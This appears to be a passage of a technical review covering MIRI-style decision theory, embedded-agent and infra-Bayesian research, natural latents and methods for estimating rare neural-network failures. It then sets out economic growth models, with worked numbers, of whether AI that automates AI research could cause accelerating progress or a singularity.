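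The dispute over the bomb case is mostly about whether a theory should judge single acts or whole policies. MacAskill's other objections are more serious, because they imply that the theory gives no definite advice. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts $1 million in a closed box only if she expects the agent to leave behind an open box containing $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares think the agent should take only the closed box. But suppose the predictor bases her prediction on the agent's nationality, because Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. She isn't running the agent's decision procedure, so the theory would apparently recommend taking both boxes.

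There may be no definite fact about whether two machines run the same procedure. For example, a foreign calculator that puts a minus sign before every positive answer may be doing a different calculation, or it may be doing the same one in a country where the sign means something else.

Demski replied that the theory was vague partly by design, because it was an umbrella term for several of MIRI's ideas. He thought updateless decision theory was clearer, though his defence of it did not cover games with several players or uncertainty about mathematics. As an alternative, MacAskill proposed using causal decision theory to judge both acts and what sort of agent to be. He expected the best procedure for an AI to be far messier than any of these theories and to depend on the AI's circumstances.

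*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) presented functional decision theory in the *Journal of Philosophy*, but the dispute over the theory continues. According to *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026), it has reached an impasse in which neither side will give up its intuitions. Both sides rely on thought experiments rather than tests of trained AI systems.

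### Agents that predict one another

Löb's theorem can help programs cooperate in some cases where they can read each other's code. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A program called FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. When two FairBots meet, a proof that both cooperate would make both cooperate. Each can prove this conditional statement, so by Löb's theorem each can prove that both cooperate, and they do. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), researchers have now checked this kind of cooperation by machine.

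Agents that can't read each other's code have to learn about each other from behaviour. A Bayesian learner's predictions will become accurate if it gives the truth some positive probability at the start, a condition game theorists call a *grain of truth*. Two learners may both fail to meet this condition, because each needs the other's strategy on its list of possibilities, and each learner's strategy depends on its list. Adding a missing strategy to one learner's list can change that learner's best strategy to one missing from the other's list.

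MIRI's researchers dealt with this circularity with a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about a program's likely output, even when the program consults the same oracle. It avoids paradoxes by answering some borderline questions at random. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) proves that, for programs with any finite set of outputs, a computer can approximate such an oracle by revising its answers until they settle. Wyeth and Hutter think that a version of AIXI with such an oracle is an excellent model of an embedded agent. But this version still has unlimited computing power, so they can't say how it would treat recursive self-improvement.

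*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), presents an alternative to the oracle. The group is mostly from Google and includes Hutter. Their agents hold beliefs about whole universes that contain the agents themselves, and use a prediction method that can reason about other agents using the same method. The main theorem is that agents with a grain of truth come to play strategies that are nearly optimal by their own beliefs, including beliefs about how their choices correlate with other agents' choices.

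Such an agent can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, because its own cooperation is evidence that the copy will cooperate too. Yudkowsky and Soares wanted to replace this evidential reasoning. The theorems concern ideal agents, although Meulemans and colleagues also discuss what the results might imply for current AI systems.

### Planning for the worst case

An agent much smaller than its world can't expect any of its hypotheses to be exactly true. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed *infra-Bayesianism*, which allows hypotheses that describe only part of the world. For example, a household robot might have precise probabilities for how objects move but only a range of possibilities for what people will do.

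Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, define an *imprecise belief* as a set of probability distributions that contains every mixture of its members. The value of an action is its expected reward under the worst distribution in the set, and the agent looks for the action with the highest such value. Its *regret* after *T* decisions is:

regret = *T* × (the best reward per decision that it could have guaranteed) − (its expected total reward)

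Appel and Kosoy proved that, for two classes of problem, an agent can keep its total regret to roughly the square root of the number of decisions. A hundred times as many decisions therefore raises the limit on total regret only about tenfold, and the limit per decision falls to about a tenth. Their algorithm would take too much computation to be practical. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) takes up that problem for simple repeated choices.

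*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) introduced the first working agent of this kind. In one test, the agent chose repeatedly between two arms that paid out with probabilities of 30% and 70%. In "risky" worlds, choosing the 70% arm also carried some chance of losing 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world.

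| Share of worlds that were risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Caution protected the agent when its estimate of the danger was badly wrong, but made it perform worse when the world was nearly always safe. A Bayesian agent with the right estimate did just as well as the cautious agent in the risky worlds.

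Aryal and colleagues also tried Newcomb's problem with $10 in the closed box and $1 in the open one. If the predictor's accuracy is α, taking one box earns 10α dollars on average and taking both earns 11 − 10α, so taking one box is better when α is above 55%. The agent switched from two boxes to one at that point. However, its programmers had given it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. The program handles only small problems with a few possible outcomes and doesn't use neural networks, so this is still far from an application to modern AI systems.

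### Concepts that survive a change of theory

In MIRI's diamond example, an AI needs to find its old goal in a new theory of physics. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, studied when one agent can be sure that its concepts will translate into another's. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations but explain them with different hidden variables. A variable is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

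- Mediation: for someone who knows the variable, neither observation gives any further information about the other.
- Redundancy: either observation alone is enough to work out the variable.

Temperature is an example for two distant regions of a gas at equilibrium. Someone can determine the temperature from either region, and once they know it, they can learn nothing more about the molecules in one region by studying the other.

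Wentworth and Lorell proved that if Alice's variable is a natural latent, it can be calculated from any variable Bob might use that meets the mediation condition. This is because each observation contains the information in Alice's variable, and Bob's variable captures everything the observations share. Only natural latents offer this guarantee, because Bob could use either observation itself as his variable, so Alice's must be calculable from each one alone. If the conditions hold only approximately, so does the result.

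Many sets of observations have no natural latent, and nobody has proved that the concepts people most want an AI to share, such as harm or consent, are natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell cite evidence that different neural networks develop similar internal representations, but their main results are theorems rather than tests of trained networks.

### Estimating rare failures

MIRI wanted proofs partly because tests can miss rare failures. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose researchers include Christiano, is developing *heuristic arguments*, which estimate a system's behaviour from its internal structure without the certainty of a proof.

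*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to simple neural networks. Researchers usually estimate a network's average output by running it on many random inputs. Wu and colleagues instead start with a mathematical description of all the inputs and calculate how each layer changes it. They track the averages of the values, how the values vary together, and how their distribution departs from a bell curve.

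To reach a typical error of ε on a network with *n* neurons in each layer, sampling takes time proportional to *n*²/ε². Wu and colleagues proved that their best method takes time proportional to *n*/ε² when ε is small enough and the number of layers is fixed. In experiments with 256 neurons per layer, its mean squared error was sometimes less than a hundredth of sampling's for the same amount of computation. Its advantage grew as the event whose probability they were estimating became rarer, which matters most for catastrophic failures.

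These networks had random weights and were untrained. Wu and colleagues did use their estimates to train one small network to imitate another with random weights. The method also needs an exact mathematical description of the inputs, which is available for board games and simulated physics but not for people's requests to a chatbot.

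## Growth models of AI that automates AI research

The philosophical debate about rapid self-improvement came down to whether algorithmic efficiency more than doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Economists arrive at the same question from economic growth theory. The forerunners were Aghion and colleagues' 2017 work and Davidson's 2023 model. Many later models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995.

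### Jones's equation for ideas

During the twentieth century the number of researchers grew exponentially, but economic growth stayed roughly constant. Jones's model explains this by assuming that ideas become harder to find as technology advances. Applied to AI, his equation is:

d*A*/d*t* = δ *L*^λ *A*^(1−β)

- *A* is algorithmic efficiency. It doubles when new methods let developers reach the same capability with half the computation. The left-hand side, d*A*/d*t*, is the speed at which it rises.
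- *L* is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is.
- λ measures how much extra labour helps. It is at most 1, because people who work at the same time duplicate some of one another's work and have to coordinate. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 52% faster.
- β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.4, each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate that a given team can achieve by about 24%.

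Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of efficiency, δ *L*^λ *A*^(−β). With a constant number of human researchers, this rate falls as *A* rises, and if β is 0.4, each doubling takes about 32% longer than the last. Steady growth requires *L*^λ to rise as fast as *A*^β, so the workforce has to keep growing. If research labour grows by 2% a year, efficiency eventually grows by λ/β times 2%, or 3% a year with these values. According to Ord, Jones's original paper already contained a feedback loop in which better technology allowed the population to grow and the larger population kept technology advancing.

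### Replacing researchers with AI

Now suppose AI does all the research. The amount of labour is then the computing power available to run AI researchers, *C*, multiplied by algorithmic efficiency:

*L* = *C* × *A*

For example, if a data centre can run 10,000 AI researchers and better algorithms halve the computation each one needs, it can run 20,000. Solomonoff and Moravec made the same substitution in their models of AI improving computer hardware. Putting *C* × *A* in place of *L* gives:

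d*A*/d*t* = δ *C*^λ *A*^(1+λ−β)

Dividing by *A* again gives a growth rate of δ *C*^λ *A*^(λ−β). If the stock of chips is fixed, progress accelerates when λ is greater than β, slows down when λ is smaller, and makes efficiency grow exponentially when the two are equal.

Take a λ of 0.6 and a β of 0.4. When efficiency doubles, the AI workforce doubles too, which makes progress 52% faster. Ideas are also harder to find, which makes it 24% slower. The combined effect is a growth rate about 15% higher, so the next doubling takes about 87% as long. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes 10.4 and the third 9.1. All the later doublings, however many there are, fit into a total of 12/(1 − 0.8706), or about 93 months. Swapping the two values makes each doubling about 15% longer than the one before:

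| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 | λ = 0.4, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months |
| Time to ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) | 5.8 years | 20 years |
| Eleventh doubling | 3 months | 4 years |
| Long run | Singularity after 93 months | Ever slower growth |

The date of the singularity is very sensitive to the inputs. With a λ of 0.55 and a β of 0.45, it comes after about 179 months instead of 93, and if both are 0.5, it never comes. Researchers know both numbers far too imprecisely to take such a date seriously, even as a rough guide.

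In this model the AI researchers become cheaper to run but no more intelligent. Ord therefore calls the result an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion. He thinks the model gives something of a lower bound, since a company could also use its AI researchers to make AI more intelligent. But it is a lower bound only if nothing outside the equation slows the process. The equation omits, for instance, the time it takes to train a new system and any need for chips to run experiments.

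### The meaning of r

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson write that progress accelerates if *r* is above one, where *r* is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In Jones's equation, *r* equals λ/β.

Eth and Davidson use *r* for λ/β, while Ord uses it for the exponent 1 + λ − β. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, *r* is 1.5 by the first definition and 1.2 by the second. Both exceed one exactly when λ exceeds β, so either shows whether progress accelerates, but their values can't be compared directly. Below, *r* means λ/β.

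Eth and Davidson illustrate the threshold with imaginary AI researchers who each write one paper a month. Once they have written enough papers, efficiency doubles and the same chips can run twice as many researchers. The table compares two cases, one where each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last and one where it takes one and a half times as many.

| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed (tripling) | Months | Papers needed (rising by half) | Months |
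|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

Ideas get harder to find in both cases. When the number of papers triples, *r* is about 0.6 and each doubling takes longer than the last. When it rises by half, *r* is about 1.7, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last, and the model reaches a singularity after eight months.

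The value of *r* does not determine the pace, because different pairs of λ and β can give the same ratio. An *r* of 1.5 could come from a λ of 0.6 and a β of 0.4, or from a λ of 1 and a β of 0.67. With the second pair, AI researchers never duplicate one another's work, and each doubling takes 79% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the second pair leads to a singularity after 58 months and the first pair after 93. Eth and Davidson's figures for the pace assume a λ of 1, so they show progress speeding up or slowing down more sharply than it would if researchers duplicated some work.

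Progress can also be fast while it is slowing down. Suppose *r* is 0.7 and software is doubling every month when AI takes over the research. The first doubling takes a month and the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves roughly thirtyfold in a little under a year. Eth and Davidson estimate very roughly that this matches the yearly improvement in today's most advanced systems, which also benefit from more and better chips.

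The assumption that each doubling of effort yields a fixed number of doublings of software has some support. Researchers tend to find the easiest ideas first, and a good idea usually improves a system by some percentage rather than a fixed amount. In industries from shipbuilding to solar panels, each doubling of cumulative production has cut costs by a fairly constant percentage, sometimes for decades. But these trends are only indirect evidence about research, because much of the gain in production comes from workers learning on the job. Forethought acknowledges that a mistake in this assumption could overturn the analysis. The ratio also cannot stay fixed forever, since *r* has to fall to zero as software approaches the best that physics allows on a given set of chips.

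### Three feedback loops

AI can improve its own hardware as well as its software. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) separates three loops and gives a rough probability that each would sustain accelerating progress without the others, if people did nothing to slow it:

| Feedback loop | What AI does | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Finds better training methods, creates training data and makes better use of trained systems | 50% |
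| Chip technology | Does the research and design work of companies such as NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML | 65% |
| Chip production | Controls robots that build more chips and chip factories | 80% |

The chip production loop starts close to the threshold, with an *r* of about one. If robots can do all the work, doubling the number of robots doubles the rate at which they can build more. Any improvement in the robots raises *r*, though it would be lower if raw materials became harder to extract. This loop is the most likely to accelerate, but it would probably take the longest to get going because it depends most on factories and mines.

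When several loops run together, their values of *r* add up. This is because the amount of AI labour depends on the product of software efficiency, chip quality and the number of chips, and when quantities multiply, their doublings add. If doubling cumulative research effort produces 0.7 doublings of software efficiency and 0.5 doublings of chip quality, neither loop would accelerate alone, but together they produce 1.2 doublings of AI labour, so progress speeds up. Forethought puts the probability of acceleration at about 75% for software and chip technology together and 90% for all three loops.

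These probabilities are informal judgements in what Forethought calls a rough research note. The values of *r* for the three loops are also partly correlated. For example, if more intelligence turned out to help research little, all three loops would be weaker than expected. Having three loops therefore protects less against a wrong assumption than it would if the values were independent.

### Feedback between sectors and through the economy

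Adding up values of *r* works when every loop produces the same thing, AI labour. Sectors can also help one another in other ways, and growth can finance more research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models any number of connected research sectors. It finds that growth becomes explosive if the combined feedback between sectors and through the economy is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

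Cunningham and colleagues explain how to check this condition. A researcher takes the quantities that build up over time, such as algorithms, data and chips, and records for each pair how much faster one accumulates when the other is 1% larger. These numbers form a square matrix, and growth accelerates if its largest eigenvalue is above one. This eigenvalue is roughly the percentage by which accumulation speeds up when all the quantities rise by about 1% in the right proportions. With only one quantity, the eigenvalue is the exponent 1 + λ − β.

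Suppose the exponent is 0.8 for both software and chip design, so progress in each would slow down if the other stood still. If a 1% improvement in either one also speeds up the other by 0.3%, the eigenvalue is 1.1 and both accelerate. If software helps chip design but chip design doesn't help software, there is no feedback loop between them, and the eigenvalue stays at 0.8 however much chip design benefits.

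The other kind of feedback comes from investment. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by the same group in World Commerce Review, explains that investment alone cannot produce explosive growth in an ordinary economy, because extra machines add less and less output when the number of workers is fixed. AI weakens that limit by letting capital do some of the workers' tasks. Growth explodes if each dollar spent on running AI ultimately returns more than a dollar of output.

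World population growth is a historical example of such a loop. More people produced more food and more ideas for farming, which supported still more people. According to Forethought, the population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and its next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. The acceleration ended in the later twentieth century, when families had fewer children as they became richer, so extra output no longer led to extra people. A company that spends its revenue on chips to run AI workers can expand its workforce without anyone having more children, though it still depends on customers, investors and chip factories.

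Cunningham and colleagues add two economic routes to the *r* of the software loop. More capable AI raises output, which pays for more training compute and data. Higher output also pays for more chips to run both experiments and AI researchers. Acceleration requires the three contributions to sum to more than one. If strong enough, the route through training compute and data could cause acceleration even without better algorithms. "Output" can mean a country's economy or the revenue of one AI company. They think the company version is already happening, but they expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the software loop.

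Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. When AI does all software research and automates only 5% of other sectors, the simulation reaches a singularity within six years. The six-year figure deserves little weight, because small changes in the inputs can move the date by years. The small amount of automation required outside software is more informative. Davidson and colleagues add that bottlenecks do not overturn the result if the automation of tasks advances fast enough.

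### Multiplying effects around a loop

The basic model assumes that doubling efficiency always doubles useful AI labour. Cunningham and colleagues drop this assumption and divide the loop into steps that researchers might measure separately. Each step has an *elasticity*, the percentage change in a result caused by a 1% change in an input.

Their baseline model has two routes from better algorithms to faster improvement of algorithms. In the direct route, existing ideas make new ones easier or harder to find. In the second route, the core loop, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. The strength of each route is the product of the elasticities along it, and progress accelerates if the two strengths add up to more than one.

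With a λ of 0.6 and a β of 0.4, the direct route has an elasticity of 1 − β, or 0.6. If a 1% gain in efficiency raises AI capability by 1%, which speeds up algorithmic progress by 0.6%, the core loop also has a strength of 0.6. The total is 1.2, so progress accelerates, as it did in the basic model. But if a 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by only 0.5%, the core loop falls to 0.3 and the total to 0.9, so this one weak step makes progress slow down, even when AI does a great deal of research.

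Steps can also weaken over time. AI systems might get better at writing code but lack the judgement to choose good projects, in which case human researchers would slow the work. Chips for experiments, training or running AI researchers could become scarce, as could high-quality data. An acceleration may not last, although Cunningham and colleagues think even a temporary one would be notable.

AI might help with only part of the work, which could cause what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose training a system involves two processes that each use half the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces that process's computation to zero, overall efficiency only doubles. A process can also be close to its own limit. If code uses a chip at 50% of its maximum speed, research can make the code at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to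 help most where checking results takes few resources, as when researchers make a trained system run faster, and less with new neural network designs, which take many resources to test.

This approach has a practical advantage over a full equation for research because it requires knowing only the current elasticities and whether they are changing, rather than how human and AI researchers combine at every level of ability. Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration suggests that the loops are still too weak for self-sustaining acceleration but are getting stronger.

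### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish *narrow* capabilities, which improve algorithms, from *broad* capabilities, which raise economic output. Only narrow capabilities feed back into AI research. A company could therefore find better algorithms faster and faster while its systems slowly became more useful for other work, perhaps because there was too little data on that work to train them.

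Explosive growth in the efficiency of algorithms accelerates broad capabilities only if the benefit of each gain doesn't shrink too quickly. Suppose the total elasticity for algorithms is 1.2, so the growth rate of their efficiency rises by about 15% with each doubling of efficiency. If the benefit to broad capabilities of a given percentage gain in efficiency falls by 19% with each doubling, broad capabilities grow about 7% more slowly after each doubling.

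This distinction partly answers Chalmers's question of whether a self-amplifying ability would bring other important abilities with it. Whether it does depends on how closely the abilities are connected, which can change as AI improves. Cunningham and colleagues admit that their sharp division is a simplification. A narrow acceleration might plausibly cover mathematics and most programming as well as AI research, because answers are easier to check in those fields. Progress could later spread to work that is harder to check.

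### Why AI research needs both more automation and cheaper AI

Tadepalli also objects that the basic model treats many weak researchers as equivalent to one strong researcher. This implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible.

Tadepalli instead divides AI research into tasks, as Aghion and colleagues did for the economy. Humans can do every task, and AI can do a growing share of them. The tasks are complements, so extra work on one only partly replaces work on another. A number σ between 0 and 1 measures how easily this replacement happens, with 0 meaning not at all.

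Technology improves AI research in two ways in this model. A 1% advance raises the output of each chip on automated tasks by η%, which Tadepalli calls efficiency, and shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do by μ%, which he calls capability. With fixed numbers of chips and human researchers, a software intelligence explosion requires both of these conditions:

- Efficiency: λη > β
- Capability: λμ > (1 − σ)β

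The first condition is close to the one in the basic model, and identical to it if η is 1. The second requires the human-only share of tasks to shrink fast enough. For example, if λ is 0.6, β is 0.4 and σ is 0.5, each doubling of the technology level must raise a chip's output by more than 59% and cut the human-only share by more than 21%.

The example of a company with 100 human researchers and a σ of 0.5 shows why both are necessary. The table gives the most research the company can do, measured in equivalent human researchers, for different amounts of AI labour and different shares of tasks that AI can perform.

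| AI labour | 50% of tasks automatable | 90% automatable | 99% automatable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 364 | 1,099 | 1,100 |
| 10,000 | 396 | 5,525 | 10,100 |
| 1,000,000 | 400 | 9,920 | About 505,000 |

If AI can do only half the tasks, a thousandfold increase in AI labour raises the company's research output by just 10%, because human researchers are the bottleneck. They can concentrate on the remaining tasks, but their number cannot grow. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, output is limited to 100 times what the humans could produce alone. If σ were 0, the limit would be only ten times, the figure from the simple bottleneck arithmetic behind Thorstad's objection.

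Automating more tasks without adding AI labour also reaches a limit. A company with 1,000 units of AI labour gains almost nothing when the automatable share rises from 90% to 99%, because the same chips have to cover more tasks. Total research cannot exceed the company's 1,100 units of labour. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth in Jones's model, since both increase the number of researchers.

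In Tadepalli's model, AI never automates every task, but an explosion can still happen if the share of tasks that only humans can do keeps shrinking quickly enough. Aghion and colleagues emphasised full automation as the condition for explosive growth, and Eth and Davidson began their analysis at the point where AI could do all AI research. Tadepalli's model is easier to compare with current data because researchers can observe how quickly automation is advancing before it is complete. His calibration suggests that efficiency is more likely than capability to be the limiting factor.

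Tadepalli's model is still partly open to his own objection. Within a single task, it treats doing the work better as equivalent to doing it with fewer resources, so many mediocre attempts at a proof count for as much as one good one. Tadepalli finds this more acceptable for one task than for research as a whole. The assumption is reasonable for work such as speeding up code, where a computer can pick out the best of many attempts, but weaker for deciding which research problem to work on. The model also counts only the computing power that runs AI researchers, not the chips they would need for experiments and for training their successors. If those chips ran short, an explosion might not happen even if both conditions were met.

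## Limits that the standard growth models leave out

Developers have to turn an idea into a working system before that system can help find the next idea, but in the equations of the previous section, any gain in algorithmic efficiency speeds up research immediately. Ord showed that the length of this cycle, the generation time, determines whether AI capability could go to infinity in finite time. The equations also put no limit on how many AI researchers can usefully work at once, and most leave out the possibility that those researchers become more intelligent.

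### Solomonoff's and Moravec's models

*The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) assumes that the cost of computing halves every four years when only people work on it. In his model, once AI systems equal to the whole community of computer scientists join in, research goes twice as fast and the cost halves in two years. People spend a fixed sum each year on more AI researchers, and the sum buys more of them as computing gets cheaper.

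In Solomonoff's model, if machines equal to the human community cost $100 million and people spend $10 million a year on them, computing power per dollar becomes infinite after about 11 years. With ten times the spending, this takes about four and a half years, and with a tenth of the spending, a little over 21. Solomonoff wrote that such infinities usually mean the equations have stopped being valid, but he thought growth of at least a hundredfold within the 11 years was very likely.

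Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, asked how weak the feedback could be and still produce a singularity. In his model, computing power depends on the world's knowledge, and computers add to that knowledge at a rate that depends on their power. If computing power is proportional to knowledge, growth is exponential. If it is proportional to the square of knowledge, there is a singularity.

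Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, looked more closely at the boundary between growth that becomes infinite in finite time and growth that stays finite. He started with the equation d*x*/d*t* = *x*^*p*, with *x* equal to 1 at time 0. The singularity comes at time 1 when *p* is 2, at time 10 when *p* is 1.1, and at time 100 when *p* is 1.01. He then replaced *x*^*p* with *x*(1 + log *x*), which rises only slightly faster than *x*. By time 3, *x* has grown about 190-million-fold, compared with twentyfold for ordinary exponential growth, but it remains finite at all times.

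The standard growth models use a power of *A*, so any faster-than-exponential growth in them ends in a singularity. The same is true of Tadepalli's model, where the conditions for self-sustaining acceleration and for a singularity are identical. This result comes from the type of equation the modellers chose and is not evidence about AI.

### Ord's theorem

Ord replaced the continuous equation with a series of separate cycles. Let *T*ₙ be the generation time of the *n*th cycle and Δ*A*ₙ the amount by which it raises capability. His theorem is:

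*Capability becomes infinite in finite time if and only if the sum of all the* T*ₙ is finite and the sum of all the* Δ*A*ₙ *grows without limit.*

If the cycle times have no finite sum, only finitely many cycles fit in before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite on that date. If the gains have a finite sum, capability can never rise by more than that sum. If the cycle times have a finite sum and the gains do not, infinitely many cycles finish by a definite date, and capability passes every finite level before then.

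Ord illustrates this with a simplified version of Solomonoff's model. In it, AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. They run on those computers, so they achieve the next doubling in one year, the next in half a year, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years, so there is a singularity at the end of year 4.

Even if cycle times shrink towards zero, an endless series of cycles may never finish. If the cycles take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the first thousand take about 7.5 years in total and the first million about 14.4, and the total grows without limit. If they take 1 year, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, all the cycles finish within 1.65 years.

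The size of the gains matters much less than how quickly the cycles shorten. If the *n*th cycle takes 1/*n* years and multiplies capability by 2^*A*, growth is extraordinarily fast, but there is no singularity. If the *n*th cycle instead takes 1/*n*^1.01 years and adds only 1/*n* to capability, growth is very slow for decades, but capability becomes infinite after about 101 years.

### A shortest possible cycle

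Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Replacing the most advanced method of printing chips could take decades, and designing a better way to train a large model takes months. Redesigning the software that connects a model to its tools can take seconds, but that software is only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, so a loop that improved only the software would soon run out of gains.

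If no doubling in Solomonoff's example can take less than one month, the first five take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and each later one takes a month.

| Time since the start | Speed with no shortest cycle | Speed with a one-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 times | 2 times |
| 3 years | 4 times | 4 times |
| 4 years | Infinite | 64 times |
| 5 years | – | About 262,000 times |
| 6 years | – | About 1.1 billion times |

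After the fifth doubling, growth is only exponential, but speed still rises about 4,000-fold a year. Ord thinks progress in a real explosion might be exponential at a human pace, then faster than exponential while cycles get shorter, then exponential again at a machine pace, and finally level off.

Growth can also stay faster than exponential when every cycle takes the same time, provided the gains keep increasing. The equation d*A*/d*t* = *A*², with capability *A* starting at 1 and time measured in months, has a singularity after one month. If the same rule applies in monthly steps, so that each cycle adds *A*² to *A*, capability stays finite after any number of months, but it grows from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million after five months.

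Faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity is therefore the default in Ord's model. It requires only that the gain from each cycle rises more than proportionally with capability. A singularity also requires cycle times to shrink quickly towards zero.

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar result with an equation in which current research depends on past AI capability. Any fixed delay between the two, however short, removes the singularity. In the long run, the total number of doublings is multiplied by *r* during each delay. With an *r* of 1.5 and a delay of three months, that total grows about fivefold a year. Letting improvements arrive at random times had less effect than adding a delay, because the threshold for an explosion stayed the same and only its date became a range of possible dates.

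The process can still be fast under these limits. If capability rose by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second, 30% in the third and so on, it would be about 310 times higher after a year, even though this pattern of growth never reaches a singularity.

Ord's result makes forecasting harder. Whether growth reaches a singularity depends on the whole future course of the cycles, so no measurement over a limited period can determine whether it will. He suggests governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times.

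### Time to retrain models

Training a leading AI system from scratch takes about three months. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that retraining would slow an explosion but not prevent it. With the λ of 0.6 and β of 0.4 used in the previous section, the pace of research doubles after every five doublings of efficiency, which is also Forethought's rough central estimate. To double the pace of the whole cycle, developers must also halve the training time. They can do this by using one more doubling of efficiency to train an equally capable system with half the computation.

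The pace therefore doubles after six doublings of efficiency instead of five. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the model's singularity moves from month 93 to month 110.

This calculation assumes that developers shorten training gradually as research speeds up. Retraining causes a longer delay if training runs are still long when AI suddenly takes over the research. Forethought simulated that case, starting with software that doubles in efficiency every two to six weeks. The simulation splits computing power equally between research and continual retraining.

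| Doublings of efficiency needed to double the pace | Months to singularity without retraining | With 30-day training runs at the start | With 100-day training runs at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Forethought concludes that an intelligence explosion is unlikely to finish in under ten months if training an AI system still takes about three months when the explosion begins. Better prompts, tools and ways of running a trained system could make the explosion faster, because they don't require retraining.

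Both calculations let training times shrink towards zero, which Ord considers unrealistic, and assume that developers can do enough of the training in parallel. The dates they give for the singularity are therefore less reliable than the conclusion that progress can keep accelerating for a while despite retraining.

### How many researchers can work at once

The standard equation also assumes that doubling the research workforce speeds up progress by the same percentage however large the workforce is. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, build and test improvements, and some of those steps cannot start until others have finished.

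Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, proposes that progress depends on the smaller of two quantities. One is the research effort available. The other is the amount of effort that current tools allow people or AI systems to divide up, coordinate and put back together. He calls these tools *parallelization technology* and gives Anthropic's teams of AI agents as an example. Once AI does all the research, there are three possible cases:

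- The technology improves at least as fast as the AI workforce grows, and the standard result holds.
- It improves more slowly than the workforce grows, but fast enough for an explosion, which then takes longer.
- It improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth. Automation may raise the growth rate once, but the rate does not keep rising.

In the previous section's equation, with a λ of 0.6 and a β of 0.4, progress speeds up by 15% with each doubling of efficiency if the number of AI researchers who can usefully work at once also doubles. It speeds up by only 6% if that number rises by 74%, and not at all if it rises by 59%.

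AI research has two bottlenecks of this kind. First, training runs and experiments include calculations that must wait for the results of earlier ones. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, can shorten each one. Second, researchers have to avoid repeating one another's work, learn from one another's results and combine what they find.

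Trammell expects AI systems to be much easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share all their records. That could greatly raise the limit when automation happens, but would not remove it. Solomonoff was more optimistic in an afterword to his 1985 paper. He thought a machine *n* times as large would do far more than *n* times as much science, because its parts could share ideas directly instead of putting them into words. Neither had data on large groups of AI systems doing research.

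The limit applies to the number of researchers, not their quality. AI systems might also become more intelligent, or think in more varied ways than they do now. Trammell says that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr did.

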